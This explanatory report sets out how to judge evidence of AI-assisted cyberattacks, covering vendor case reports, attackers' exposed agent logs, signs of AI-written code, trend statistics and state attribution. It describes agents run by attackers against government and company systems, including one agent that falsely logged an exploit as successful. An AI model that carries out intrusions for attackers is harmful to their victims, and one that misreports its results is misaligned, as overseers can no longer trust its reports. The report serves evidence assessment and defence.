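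The Stack reports that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan examined the published example and found that the model had apparently invented both the bug and its fix. He could discover this because the example was public, whereas nobody outside Anthropic's circle of partners had anything comparable to examine for GTG-1002.

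Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies, and that Anthropic had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A false statement under oath would be risky, so the testimony makes the report somewhat more credible. A public statement from one recipient that it had found matching traces would be much stronger evidence.

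Common tools also leave few distinctive traces. The hash of a popular network scanner will turn up at any company that pays people to test its defences, so publishing it would cause many false alarms. But the attackers also used dedicated servers, received signals from machines they had exploited and created a backdoor account during at least one data theft. Server addresses and account names could have helped victims search their old logs, even two months later. Some addresses might have been useful only briefly, because Graham described a network that the attackers controlled and used to hide their traffic.

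Protecting victims' confidentiality is a good reason to withhold their names and other identifying details, but a weaker reason to withhold the attackers' addresses, which rarely identify a victim.

The critics were right that the public report gave defenders little to use and that outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's word. That is no reason to think the company invented the attack, since it had told the authorities and the affected organisations, any of which could have contradicted it. The evidence that the campaign happened is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact share of the work that Claude did.

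### Indicators in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) discloses more. Its section on cyber operations describes six named groups and lists indicators for five of them. Depending on the group, these cover server addresses, domain names, Telegram groups and the places where attackers sent stolen data. It also names several pieces of malware. This shows that an AI company can publish indicators without naming every victim, which weakens the case for having published none in 2025.

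The exception is GTG-10007, a group whose agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the flaws before the makers have fixed them, but that reason doesn't apply to the group's server addresses.

The newer report also gives better numbers for some cases. Anthropic says a hacktivist it calls GTG-50029 gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets, or one in three. This is much more useful than "a handful" out of "roughly 30".

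In another case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 took over the systems that run guest WiFi in hotels and redirected guests to its own servers, where it tried to install malware on their devices. Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026, which makes Anthropic's description of the method more credible. But Anthropic's account of what Claude did still depends on its own logs.

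### Logs on the attackers' own servers

Some of the best evidence about AI in real attacks comes from attackers who accidentally exposed their files. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes one such case. In June 2026, its researchers searched the internet for servers that gave the same distinctive response as known attack servers. They found 13 servers in Hong Kong. One had a publicly accessible folder of 2,431 files, including attack scripts, victims' source code and the operators' logs.

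According to Hunt.io, the logs show Claude Code running commands and keeping track of sessions while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, did the reasoning. Claude Code is a scaffold that attackers can connect to another company's model. If these operators did so, Anthropic's own logs may contain little of the attack, and a headline about "Claude" hacking governments would name the wrong model.

The stolen files are strong evidence that some of the attacks succeeded. They included a Thai government database with employees' names and national ID numbers, and the source code and encryption keys of an Afghan government application. A model can easily produce a false success message, but inventing the source code of a real application would be much harder.

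Hunt.io also separated confirmed break-ins from preparation. It found that the operators had broken into two Taiwanese organisations but had only scanned eight others. In the United States it found scans of two NASA machines and unfinished copies of two local-government websites, but no break-in. Its less careful opening summary lists "active exploitation of government systems" in Taiwan, although the two Taiwanese victims Hunt.io describes were companies. The summary also mentions more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries, but the operators had only scanned these. Readers should take such counts from the detailed sections.

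Hunt.io published 20 server addresses and two distinct file hashes. It had notified the affected organisations and the national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) a week before publication. For companies that the operators had only scanned, it gave the sector but not the name. Other firms can look for the same servers and malware, but they cannot as easily check how the work was divided between the models, because Hunt.io published only short extracts from the logs. Hunt.io also sells the search tool that its researchers used, so it benefits from a dramatic find.

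**False successes in the logs.** Hunt.io's second case, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), shows why an agent's notes are not a reliable record of an attack. One agent recorded, without good evidence, that it had exploited Apache Shiro, a security component in many Java programs. The operator's framework saved this claim and passed it to later agents. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept assigning tasks that assumed the break-in had worked. An analyst who relied on the agents' success messages would have counted a break-in that nobody could confirm.

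The evidence is far better for the same operator's attack on the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. Hunt.io found 822 account records and a 76-megabyte copy of a Windows machine's memory, which can contain passwords. The operator had downloaded the copy in 37 pieces and checked the size of each.

**Human successes credited to AI.** Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found a server that an agent had exposed on its own. When the agent's operator asked it to start a file server, it shared the whole home directory, including logs of its own attacks. The agent had used DeepSeek to look for vulnerable installations of two programs, Langflow and n8n. When its attacks on Langflow failed, it researched other flaws and switched to n8n, but it did not get into any system.

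The operator had more success by hand, using ordinary scripts to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. The manual and AI attacks together had more than 460 targets. A summary that mentioned an "AI-enabled campaign" with 460 targets and three data thefts would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly credit the thefts to AI. Unit 42 writes that the agent's workflow confirms a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". Its logs support only the narrower claim that the agent could choose targets, change its plan and attempt attacks without further instructions.

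Evidence from an exposed server can be incomplete too. The operator had deleted a list of targets, and Unit 42 found no conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the operator had set it to limit the storage of its responses. OpenAI filled in a small part from its own records, confirming that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Evidence from two companies, neither of which controls all of it, is more convincing than a longer report from one of them.

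Logs often end before the consequences of an attack are clear. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes recovered AI sessions in which Claude estimated how much money the stolen data could bring in. The logs contained no confirmation that the attacker made any money. Adding up such estimates would not measure the victims' losses, because the estimates are only the model's guesses.

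Researchers now find this kind of evidence fairly often. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a Cisco Talos study of prompt histories that hackers accidentally exposed. All of this evidence comes from attackers who made a mistake, and more careful attackers may use AI differently.

### Signs of AI authorship in code

Google had less evidence when it judged in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. It had the exploit's code, but no record of anyone asking a model to write it. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second proof of identity at login) in a popular tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password.

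Google had "high confidence" that the attacker had used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It based this judgement on the script, which had many comments written as if to teach a beginner, detailed help menus and neat textbook formatting. The script also contained an invented score on the CVSS scale, which security experts use to rate how serious a flaw is.

The signs are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script. The invented score is stronger evidence than the neat formatting, because many programmers write tidy code but few have a reason to make up a rating for a secret exploit. The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker, because the code would look the same if a person had found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the script.

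Google's separate argument for AI discovery is based on the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted the program's own login rules. Tools that search for crashes tend to miss such errors, while language models are good at spotting them. Human reviewers can spot them too, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery plausible but not nearly certain. Google's high confidence is better justified for writing the exploit than for finding the flaw.

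Some signs are harder to explain without AI. Google found that CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, contains comments marking which blocks of code do nothing. It concluded that the attackers had probably asked a model for filler to hide the malicious part. A human programmer would have little reason to label the filler. LONGSTREAM, another piece of malware, contains 32 checks of whether daylight saving time is on. These also look like filler, although a simple script could have produced them.

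Coding style will probably become less useful as evidence of whether AI wrote an attacker's code. Attackers can tell a model to leave out comments, so the absence of comments doesn't show that a human wrote the code. Honest programmers also use AI, and an attacker who copies their AI-written code will copy its style.

AI companies could provide a better test by searching their logs for distinctive lines from the script. Google did not believe the attacker had used its model, Gemini, but another company might find a match. The surrounding conversation would show whether the attacker had asked the model to find a flaw or only to write code for a known one. Outsiders cannot test the exploit because Google did not name the affected tool, but the tool's maker worked with Google and could confirm that the flaw was real.

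### What a case report should disclose

A good case report lets readers see how the authors reached each conclusion, even when it cannot include all the evidence. It should disclose:

- where the evidence came from, what period it covers and which parts are missing
- how many targets the attackers scanned, attacked, entered and stole from, as four separate numbers
- how the authors confirmed each success, and whether a victim's own records agree
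- the model, its version, the scaffold and the main tools
- what any percentage of AI work counts, which stages it covers and whether it includes preparation
- how often people gave instructions, approved a step or repaired something
- how often the model refused, failed or reported a false success
- the grounds for any inference that AI wrote the code or chose the commands
- indicators of compromise and the matching ATT&CK techniques

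Authors may fairly withhold victims' names, stolen personal data, details of unpatched flaws, working exploits and prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They may also need to keep some indicators private during an investigation, or hide how they detected the attacker. Most of these reasons expire, for example when a patch comes out or the police make an arrest. Authors should say what kind of material they have withheld and why, and publish it when the reason no longer applies.

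Sharing findings privately helps defenders but does not by itself confirm a report, because recipients can use the findings to block an attacker without checking how much of the work AI did. Before publishing its second case, Hunt.io sent its findings to national CERTs under the label TLP:AMBER, which limits who may pass them on. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels of this kind between AI companies and the US government.

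A trusted third party could check what share of the steps the agent took without direction, and the logs would not have to be published. The reviewer might be a national CERT, a government body such as AISI or CAISI, or a security firm with no stake in the result. The AI company would first give the reviewer a complete copy of the relevant logs, so that the company could not pick only the most impressive sessions. The reviewer would then draw steps at random and record whether a person had directed each one. If the agent took 170 of 200 steps without direction, its share would be 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Steps from the same attack tend to be alike, so the sample should cover every target, and the true margin would be somewhat wider.

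To check the successes, the reviewer could ask a few victims for their logs from the times when the agent was active. A command that appears in both the agent's and the victim's logs, with the same result, would show that the agent reached the victim's system. The reviewer could then publish how many intrusions it confirmed, how it counted the agent's work, which records it did not see and who paid for the review, without naming any victims.

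## Judging trends drawn from many reports

A single case report cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are or whether they are increasing, so publishers pool many cases and report a total, a share or a change over time. How much readers can trust these figures depends on how the cases came to be included.

### How counts mislead

Suppose a security firm found AI-assisted break-ins at 25 customers last year and 50 this year. If it investigated 500 break-ins last year and 1,000 this year, the share stayed at 5%. Without the denominator (the total number of cases examined), a reader can't tell whether AI-assisted attacks became more common or the firm just investigated more break-ins.

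Selection bias arises when the cases in a sample differ from those left out. Most pools of reports contain only attacks that someone detected, so they leave out the most careful attackers. If detection improves, the pool changes even if attackers behave as before.

The meaning of "AI-enabled" can change too. If attackers used AI for any purpose in 60 of 100 attacks, had a model write their malware in 15 and let an agent run the attack in two, the AI-enabled share is 60%, 15% or 2%, depending on the definition. A publisher that broadens its definition from one year to the next will report a rise even if attackers' use of AI stays the same.

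Analysts also tend to write about unusual cases, so a collection of published cases makes unusual methods look common. David Sancho, a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, made this point in Tech Monitor about the New York University prototype PromptLock and the ransomware group FunkSec, which probably used AI to help write its code. He called such examples "exceptions rather than proof of a broader pattern".

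### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summaries to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations.

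The sample includes only attackers who used Claude, whose accounts Anthropic noticed and banned, and whose records contained enough detail for the matching. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) confirms that the 832 accounts in the study are only some of those Anthropic banned in that period. The requirement for detail probably favours attackers who used agents, because an agent leaves a long trail of commands, while someone who asks a chatbot two questions leaves very little. This could partly explain why 80% of the accounts used Claude Code.

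Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement inside a network. The accounts are not a random sample of attackers, so the uncertainty in the malware figure cannot be calculated with a formula. It is much larger than the margin of error of about three percentage points that a random sample would have.

The figure for lateral movement may be low because attackers prefer ordinary tools for that stage, or because they use a model on their own machines, where no company can watch. Bans could also lower the figure, because an attacker who loses an account while still writing malware can't go on to use that account inside a victim's network.

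A count of accounts can include the same attackers several times. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, used many accounts.

The study shows that most of the banned accounts in the sample used Claude to write malware, and that some used it inside networks. These findings can help Anthropic decide which safeguards to build. They don't establish that two-thirds of all attackers write malware with AI, or that only 6.5% of attackers who use AI need it for lateral movement. The sample also excludes attackers who never use AI, so the study cannot show what share of cyberattacks involves AI.

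### The rise in higher-risk accounts

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The score reflects how concerning a case is, and they caution that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of banned accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If each period contained about half the accounts, chance would almost never produce such a large gap. The two groups therefore differed, but attackers as a whole may not have changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

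Better detection of higher-risk users could produce nearly the whole rise by itself, as the invented numbers below illustrate. In both periods, the same number of people misuse the model, and a third of them are higher-risk.

| Invented example | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk users active | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Higher-risk users active | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lower-risk users caught | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
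| Higher-risk users caught | 200 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33.3% | 55.6% |

The general rule is

H_caught / L_caught = (H / L) × (d_H / d_L)

where H and L are the numbers of higher-risk and lower-risk users, and d_H and d_L are the shares of each that the company catches. In Anthropic's data the ratio on the left rose from 0.50 to 1.28, or about 2.5-fold. Detection explains the whole rise only if Anthropic became 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk users, relative to the others. If it became 1.5 times better, the true ratio still rose about 1.7-fold.

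Anthropic's detection of misuse plausibly improved somewhat. It discovered the group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, around the start of the second period, which gave it good reason to look for similar groups. It has also updated its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, to detect the highest-risk users, so next year's figures will be even harder to compare with these.

The risk scores could also have risen without any change in what users did. The score depends partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in them might give the same behaviour a higher score. A more capable model might also raise the score by contributing more to the same request.

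The study also found that between the two periods, the use of Claude to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers moving deeper into networks could explain this shift, but catching more of the serious users would produce it too, so these numbers don't help a reader choose between the two explanations.

Anthropic concluded that malicious actors are using AI "in ways that make them more dangerous". That is a claim about uplift, but the study did not compare these actors with similar attackers who lacked AI. Anthropic's more careful statement, that the evidence is "consistent with" AI increasing the threat from attackers, is easier to defend.

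### Google DeepMind's 12,000 attempts

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 instances of attackers using or trying to use AI in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. In the abstract, they describe these as AI involvement in "cyber incidents", but in the main text they more accurately describe them as attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The data came from the use of Google's Gemini by known advanced persistent threats (skilled and often state-linked hacking groups) from more than 20 countries.

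In the examples, some users researched published vulnerabilities, one brainstormed a publicity campaign, and others wanted to automate theft from hacked Gmail accounts. Many of these attempts were only requests for information or help with code, so a headline about "12,000 AI cyberattacks" would be wrong.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued these instances, and Google DeepMind used them to design better tests of AI models. It combined them with records of real breaches to choose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. It then picked tests for the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill, since AI could make the biggest difference there. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, but newer models have long since surpassed that score.

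Rodriguez and colleagues chose the kinds of attack based on how common and harmful each one was, and on how much AI was likely to help. The last criterion makes sense for designing tests, but it favours attacks in which AI matters. The catalogue is a good guide to what known groups try to do with AI, but it cannot show how often attackers in general use AI or how often it works.

### Google's count of exploited zero-days

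According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Their report, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, lists 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

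August 2026 was far above the monthly average for any of those years. But the count does not include how attackers found each flaw, and there are several explanations besides their use of AI:

- August may have been an unusual month. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady 11 a month, the chance that at least one month in eight would have 22 or more is about 2%. If they always appeared in pairs, it would be about 18%.
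- A single attack can use several flaws. Some of the attacks that researchers uncovered in 2025 combined three or more, and each flaw counts separately.
- Investigators may be finding more of what attackers were already doing. In 2025 they uncovered more complete chains of flaws than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one flaw in a chain.
- Defenders may be exposing older attacks. Google's yearly totals go by when a flaw became public, so a flaw that attackers had exploited for months could still count towards August.
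- Spyware companies may have found more customers. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups.
- A few groups can move the total. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, while the number it attributed to groups linked to China doubled to at least ten.

AI could also raise the count by helping defenders find flaws. Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) reports that Google, with help from its own AI tools, fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. If defenders examine more code, they will probably also find more flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

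The trend also depends on whether zero-days are counted on their own or as a share of all disclosed vulnerabilities. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If there were 11 exploited zero-days in January, they equalled 0.22% of that month's disclosures, compared with 0.20% in August, so the rate barely changed even though the number of zero-days doubled. The number matters to a company defending itself, while the rate is more relevant to whether attackers are finding flaws faster than everyone else.

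Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the September analysis behind Greig's article, says AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That total includes flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch came out. Google attributed the rise to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

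This is hard to reconcile with the later zero-day figures. Eleven zero-days a month from January to July and 22 in August would total 99, more than in all of 2025. If the two sets of figures are comparable, zero-days account for about 70% of the rise in exploited vulnerabilities per month. The two analyses may have used different rules, or Google may have revised its data between them. Charrier and colleagues warn that the numbers can change as past incidents come to light.

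In the September analysis, as quoted by Greig, Google said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to use AI to analyse patches and published flaws than to discover new zero-days. Google later found a system, exploit_agent, that used AI to analyse them. This makes the explanation more plausible, but one system can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

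*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. Its subtitle made the stronger claim that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-Driven". Two of the researchers worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school, and two at the security company Safe Security.

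The paper labels eight ransomware groups AI-enabled and counts every attack by those groups as AI-enabled. It does not report checking each attack for signs of AI. The groups' totals, from 815 attacks by LockBit down to 74 by FunkSec, add up to exactly 2,272. This method would count all of a group's attacks even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to write an email. The result also depends heavily on LockBit's label. If LockBit were not labeled AI-enabled, the share would fall to 52%.

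The denominator is also a problem, because it seems to count only the attacks of ten ransomware groups. Another table in the paper lists ten "AI associated" groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's figure for "total recorded ransomware events". The 80.83% is the share of those attacks that came from eight of the ten groups. If the paper had counted all ten as AI-associated, the result would have been 100%.

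The evidence for the labels was weak. For four of the eight groups, the paper cites a CISA advisory beside the group's name. Those four carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three-quarters. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered, although they spread automatically without it.

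Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says other specialists questioned how the researchers had determined that AI was involved at all. By 31 October 2025, a day after Gooding's article, MIT had taken the paper offline. MIT Sloan also gave its accompanying article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, a more neutral title. An editor's note says the article no longer refers to the working paper, which "is being updated following recent reviews".

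A speaker also repeated the number at a conference, saying that 80% of ransomware attacks are now AI-driven, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *MIT CAMS AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*. A listener could not have known that the figure described eight groups. The paper's withdrawal shows that the figure is not a reliable estimate of the true share, but it doesn't show that the true share is low.

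### Data that would do better

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that evidence of attackers adopting AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution" of trends to AI. AI may explain a rise in attacks, but so may better detection or other changes unrelated to AI.

Their judgements differ by type of attack. One source they cite found that the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families had risen by 92.7%, but they thought AI's contribution to the growth in data and password theft was limited and probably secondary to other factors. They considered it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in phishing, because models can clearly carry out phishing and several sources had seen attackers use them for it. These are good reasons to think AI contributed, but they don't show how much.

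Firms that investigate break-ins could provide better data by reviewing every case from a set period, or a random sample, whether or not AI seemed to be involved. They would first define AI involvement, for example as "a model wrote or chose at least one command that ran on the victim's network". Two analysts would then separately judge whether each case met the definition, answering yes, no or cannot tell.

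The third answer, "cannot tell", is important because many victims keep poor logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts examine 400 cases and find 60 with AI, 140 without it and 200 in which they cannot tell. The true share of cases with AI is then between 15% and 65%. Dropping the unclear cases would give a misleadingly exact 30%.

To measure a trend, the analysts would have to apply the same definition to old and new cases. People who learned to recognise traces of AI in 2026 might find them in cases from 2025 if they looked again. The sample would still leave out victims who never noticed a break-in or couldn't afford an investigation.

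AI companies could improve their figures by publishing the total number of bans and the dates on which they changed their detection systems. They could also keep an old detector running unchanged alongside the new one. If the old detector also found a growing share of serious users, better detection would be a less likely explanation for the increase. Companies could estimate how many attackers they were missing by reviewing a random sample of security-related accounts that no detector had flagged.

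Even a perfect count of attacks that involved AI would not show how many would have happened without it. Bans offer one way to estimate this. Suppose groups that lose access to a model go from 20 attacks a month to 12, while similar groups that keep their access go from 20 to 18. Losing access would then have prevented an estimated six attacks a month. That estimate would understate AI's contribution if the banned groups switched to another model, so investigators would need to keep watching them after the ban.

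## How an attack is attributed to a state

Attribution means judging which person, group or state carried out an attack. Many threat reports name a government as well as describing how the attacker used AI. The two claims need separate evidence, because a security firm may know exactly what an intruder's tools did without knowing who paid for them. Analysts usually attribute an attack to a state in several steps, and a mistake at any step can lead them to name the wrong government.

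### What the labels mean

Headlines often don't distinguish between degrees of state involvement. An attack "from country X" may mean only that the attackers used a server there, live there or speak its language. A "state-aligned" group pursues aims that suit a government but may have no contact with it. A "state-sponsored" group receives something from the government, such as money, tools, a list of targets or protection from the police. Naming a military unit or an intelligence service is a stronger claim, because it means that government employees carried out the attack. Publishers don't all use these labels in the same way, so readers should look for the connection that a report describes.

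*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites. An intruder using the name Comodohacker issued false certificates for Google and other sites, then intercepted the email of as many as 300,000 Iranians. The intruder claimed to be Iranian, which is weak evidence that the attack came from Iran. Iran's security services would have found the emails useful, which fits the label "state-aligned". Neither fact shows that the government ordered the attack, paid for it or received the emails.

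### From traces to a cluster

Attributing an attack to a state typically involves five steps:

1. Collect the traces that the attacker left.
2. Group incidents that seem to have the same attacker into a cluster.
3. Match the cluster to a known group.
4. Identify the people or organisation behind the group.
5. Establish their connection to a government.

The traces include indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file hashes, and the attacker's habits. Attackers often reuse servers, so a server can link one attack to another. Rid and Buchanan explain that a server's value as evidence depends on who controls it. A hijacked computer may lead only to its innocent owner, a rented server can lead to sign-up records, and a machine the attackers own may show where they work.

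Finding the same malware in two attacks links them only if few people have the code. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available.

An attack's targets can suggest a motive. The code in one espionage operation contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would interest a government more than a thief. Working hours and language can suggest a location. In 2014, US prosecutors noted that a group of Chinese hackers had set their systems to check for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. The Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in malware called Careto, and signs that its developers' computers used Spanish settings. Rid and Buchanan warn that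 attackers can easily fake evidence of their working hours and language.

Attackers' mistakes are often better evidence because they are unintentional. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised the site under a username that he also used to ask for technical help. The request for help included an email address with his real name.

Many analysts use the Diamond Model to decide which incidents belong together. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) divides an attack into events, each with four main features: an adversary, a capability (the tools and methods), infrastructure and a victim. The features form the corners of a diamond, and an analyst who knows one can use it to look for the others. For example, someone with a malware sample can find the server it contacts, then search other companies' logs for that server to discover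 more victims.

Each feature also has its own confidence value. An analyst can be nearly certain about the victim and the malware but leave the adversary blank, which Caltagirone and colleagues say is common when an attack is first discovered.

Analysts then group similar events using a rule they choose. In one example from the paper, attacks belong together if they follow the same three-step process and share a server address and a malware file. This rule sorts 17 items into three groups and leaves three unassigned. A looser rule might assign them all, but it could also group unrelated attackers together because they rent from the same hosting company.

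Such mistakes can grow, because once an unrelated attack is in a cluster, its servers and tools become reasons to add more unrelated attacks. Security firms also use different methods, so one firm may count two campaigns where another counts one. A firm's claim that a new attack matches a known group is only as reliable as the firm's earlier work on that group.

### From a cluster to a government

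Finding the people behind a cluster of attacks takes different evidence from grouping the attacks together. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, did this in 2014 for a group called Putter Panda. Hartley noticed the username "cpyy" in several related break-ins and used registration records to connect it to a man named Chen Ping. An online photo album, which had pictures of military hats and equipment in a folder called "office", connected Chen to a building in Shanghai. The building was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army.

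Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, although they report that staff at Kaspersky and another security firm, FireEye, were more sceptical of research into online identities. Such a chain of evidence can fail at a step far removed from the malware. If the album had belonged to a different Chen Ping, Hartley could have been wrong about the army's involvement despite being right about every break-in.

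An army unit is part of the government, so evidence that pointed to the unit also pointed to the state. If the photographs had shown the offices of a private company, investigators would have needed more evidence to link the attack to a government. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish the operator, who does the hacking, from the customer, who benefits from it. Most technical traces come from the operator. Showing that a government was the customer takes other evidence, such as a payment, a contract or an intercepted order.

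Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the attack worked, the operational level covers its overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to increase from one level to the next. For example, investigators may learn from logs exactly how an intruder got in, but they rarely learn the motive that way.

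A wider range of sources helps most at the strategic level. Intelligence officers call this range the "aperture". In 1998, US officials discovered a series of break-ins, which became known as Moonlight Maze, at the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. Investigators combined the technical traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed them to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

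Analysts can also fill a gap in the evidence with what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Even after identifying the attackers correctly, the investigators might wrongly assume, without good evidence, that Iran had ordered the attack.

### Testing competing explanations

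Analysts often pick the explanation that seems most likely and look for evidence that fits it. They usually find plenty, because much of the same evidence would fit other explanations too. One protection against this error is to test several explanations together, a method Heuer (1999) describes in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles originally written for the CIA.

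Heuer's method has eight steps. Analysts list the possible explanations, list the evidence and arguments, and put both in a table. They remove evidence that doesn't help them choose between explanations, then try to disprove each one. Finally, they check how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, report how likely each explanation is, and say what future events would change their minds.

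In a hypothetical case, someone secretly reads a foreign ministry's email for eight months, using the malware of a group that earlier reports linked to country X. The attacker could be an intelligence service of country X, a contractor working for it, a criminal who wants money, or someone imitating the group. In the table, a plus means the evidence fits the explanation, and a minus means it does not.

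| Evidence | State service | Contractor | Criminal | Impostor | How easy to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malware matches the group's | + | + | + | + | Easy if the malware is public |
| The attacker keeps office hours in country X | + | + | + | + | Easy |
| The attacker reads diplomats' email for eight months and never asks for money | + | + | − | + | Hard, because it takes months |
| Commands come from a private server that the group used before | + | + | + | − | Hard without breaking into the server |

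The malware and the office hours fit all four explanations, so they don't help an analyst choose between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The long, unprofitable theft counts against a criminal, and the private server counts against an impostor. Nothing in the table distinguishes a state service from a contractor, so an analyst could reasonably call the attack state-sponsored but could not say that government employees carried it out.

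Suppose investigators then find an unpaid invoice on the server from a private company to a ministry in country X. The best explanation is now that a contractor carried out the attack, but that conclusion depends on a single document that anyone could have forged. If the invoice is fake, the analyst must again choose between a contractor and a state service.

An impostor is also hard to rule out, because a skilled deception leaves few signs. Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. Analysts should therefore keep the possibility of an impostor open at least until they have searched systematically for signs of one. Counting the minuses in the table is only a rough guide, because some pieces of evidence matter far more than others, and Heuer insists that analysts make the decision themselves.

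### How analysts word their judgements

US intelligence agencies follow a common standard for expressing uncertainty, known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives each of these terms a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
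| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Uncertainty adds up when an attribution depends on several judgments. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability to each of four judgments, assuming the earlier ones are right: the cluster is sound, it matches a known group, the people behind the group have been correctly identified, and those people are connected to a government. Each judgment is "very likely", but the probability that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is only "likely".

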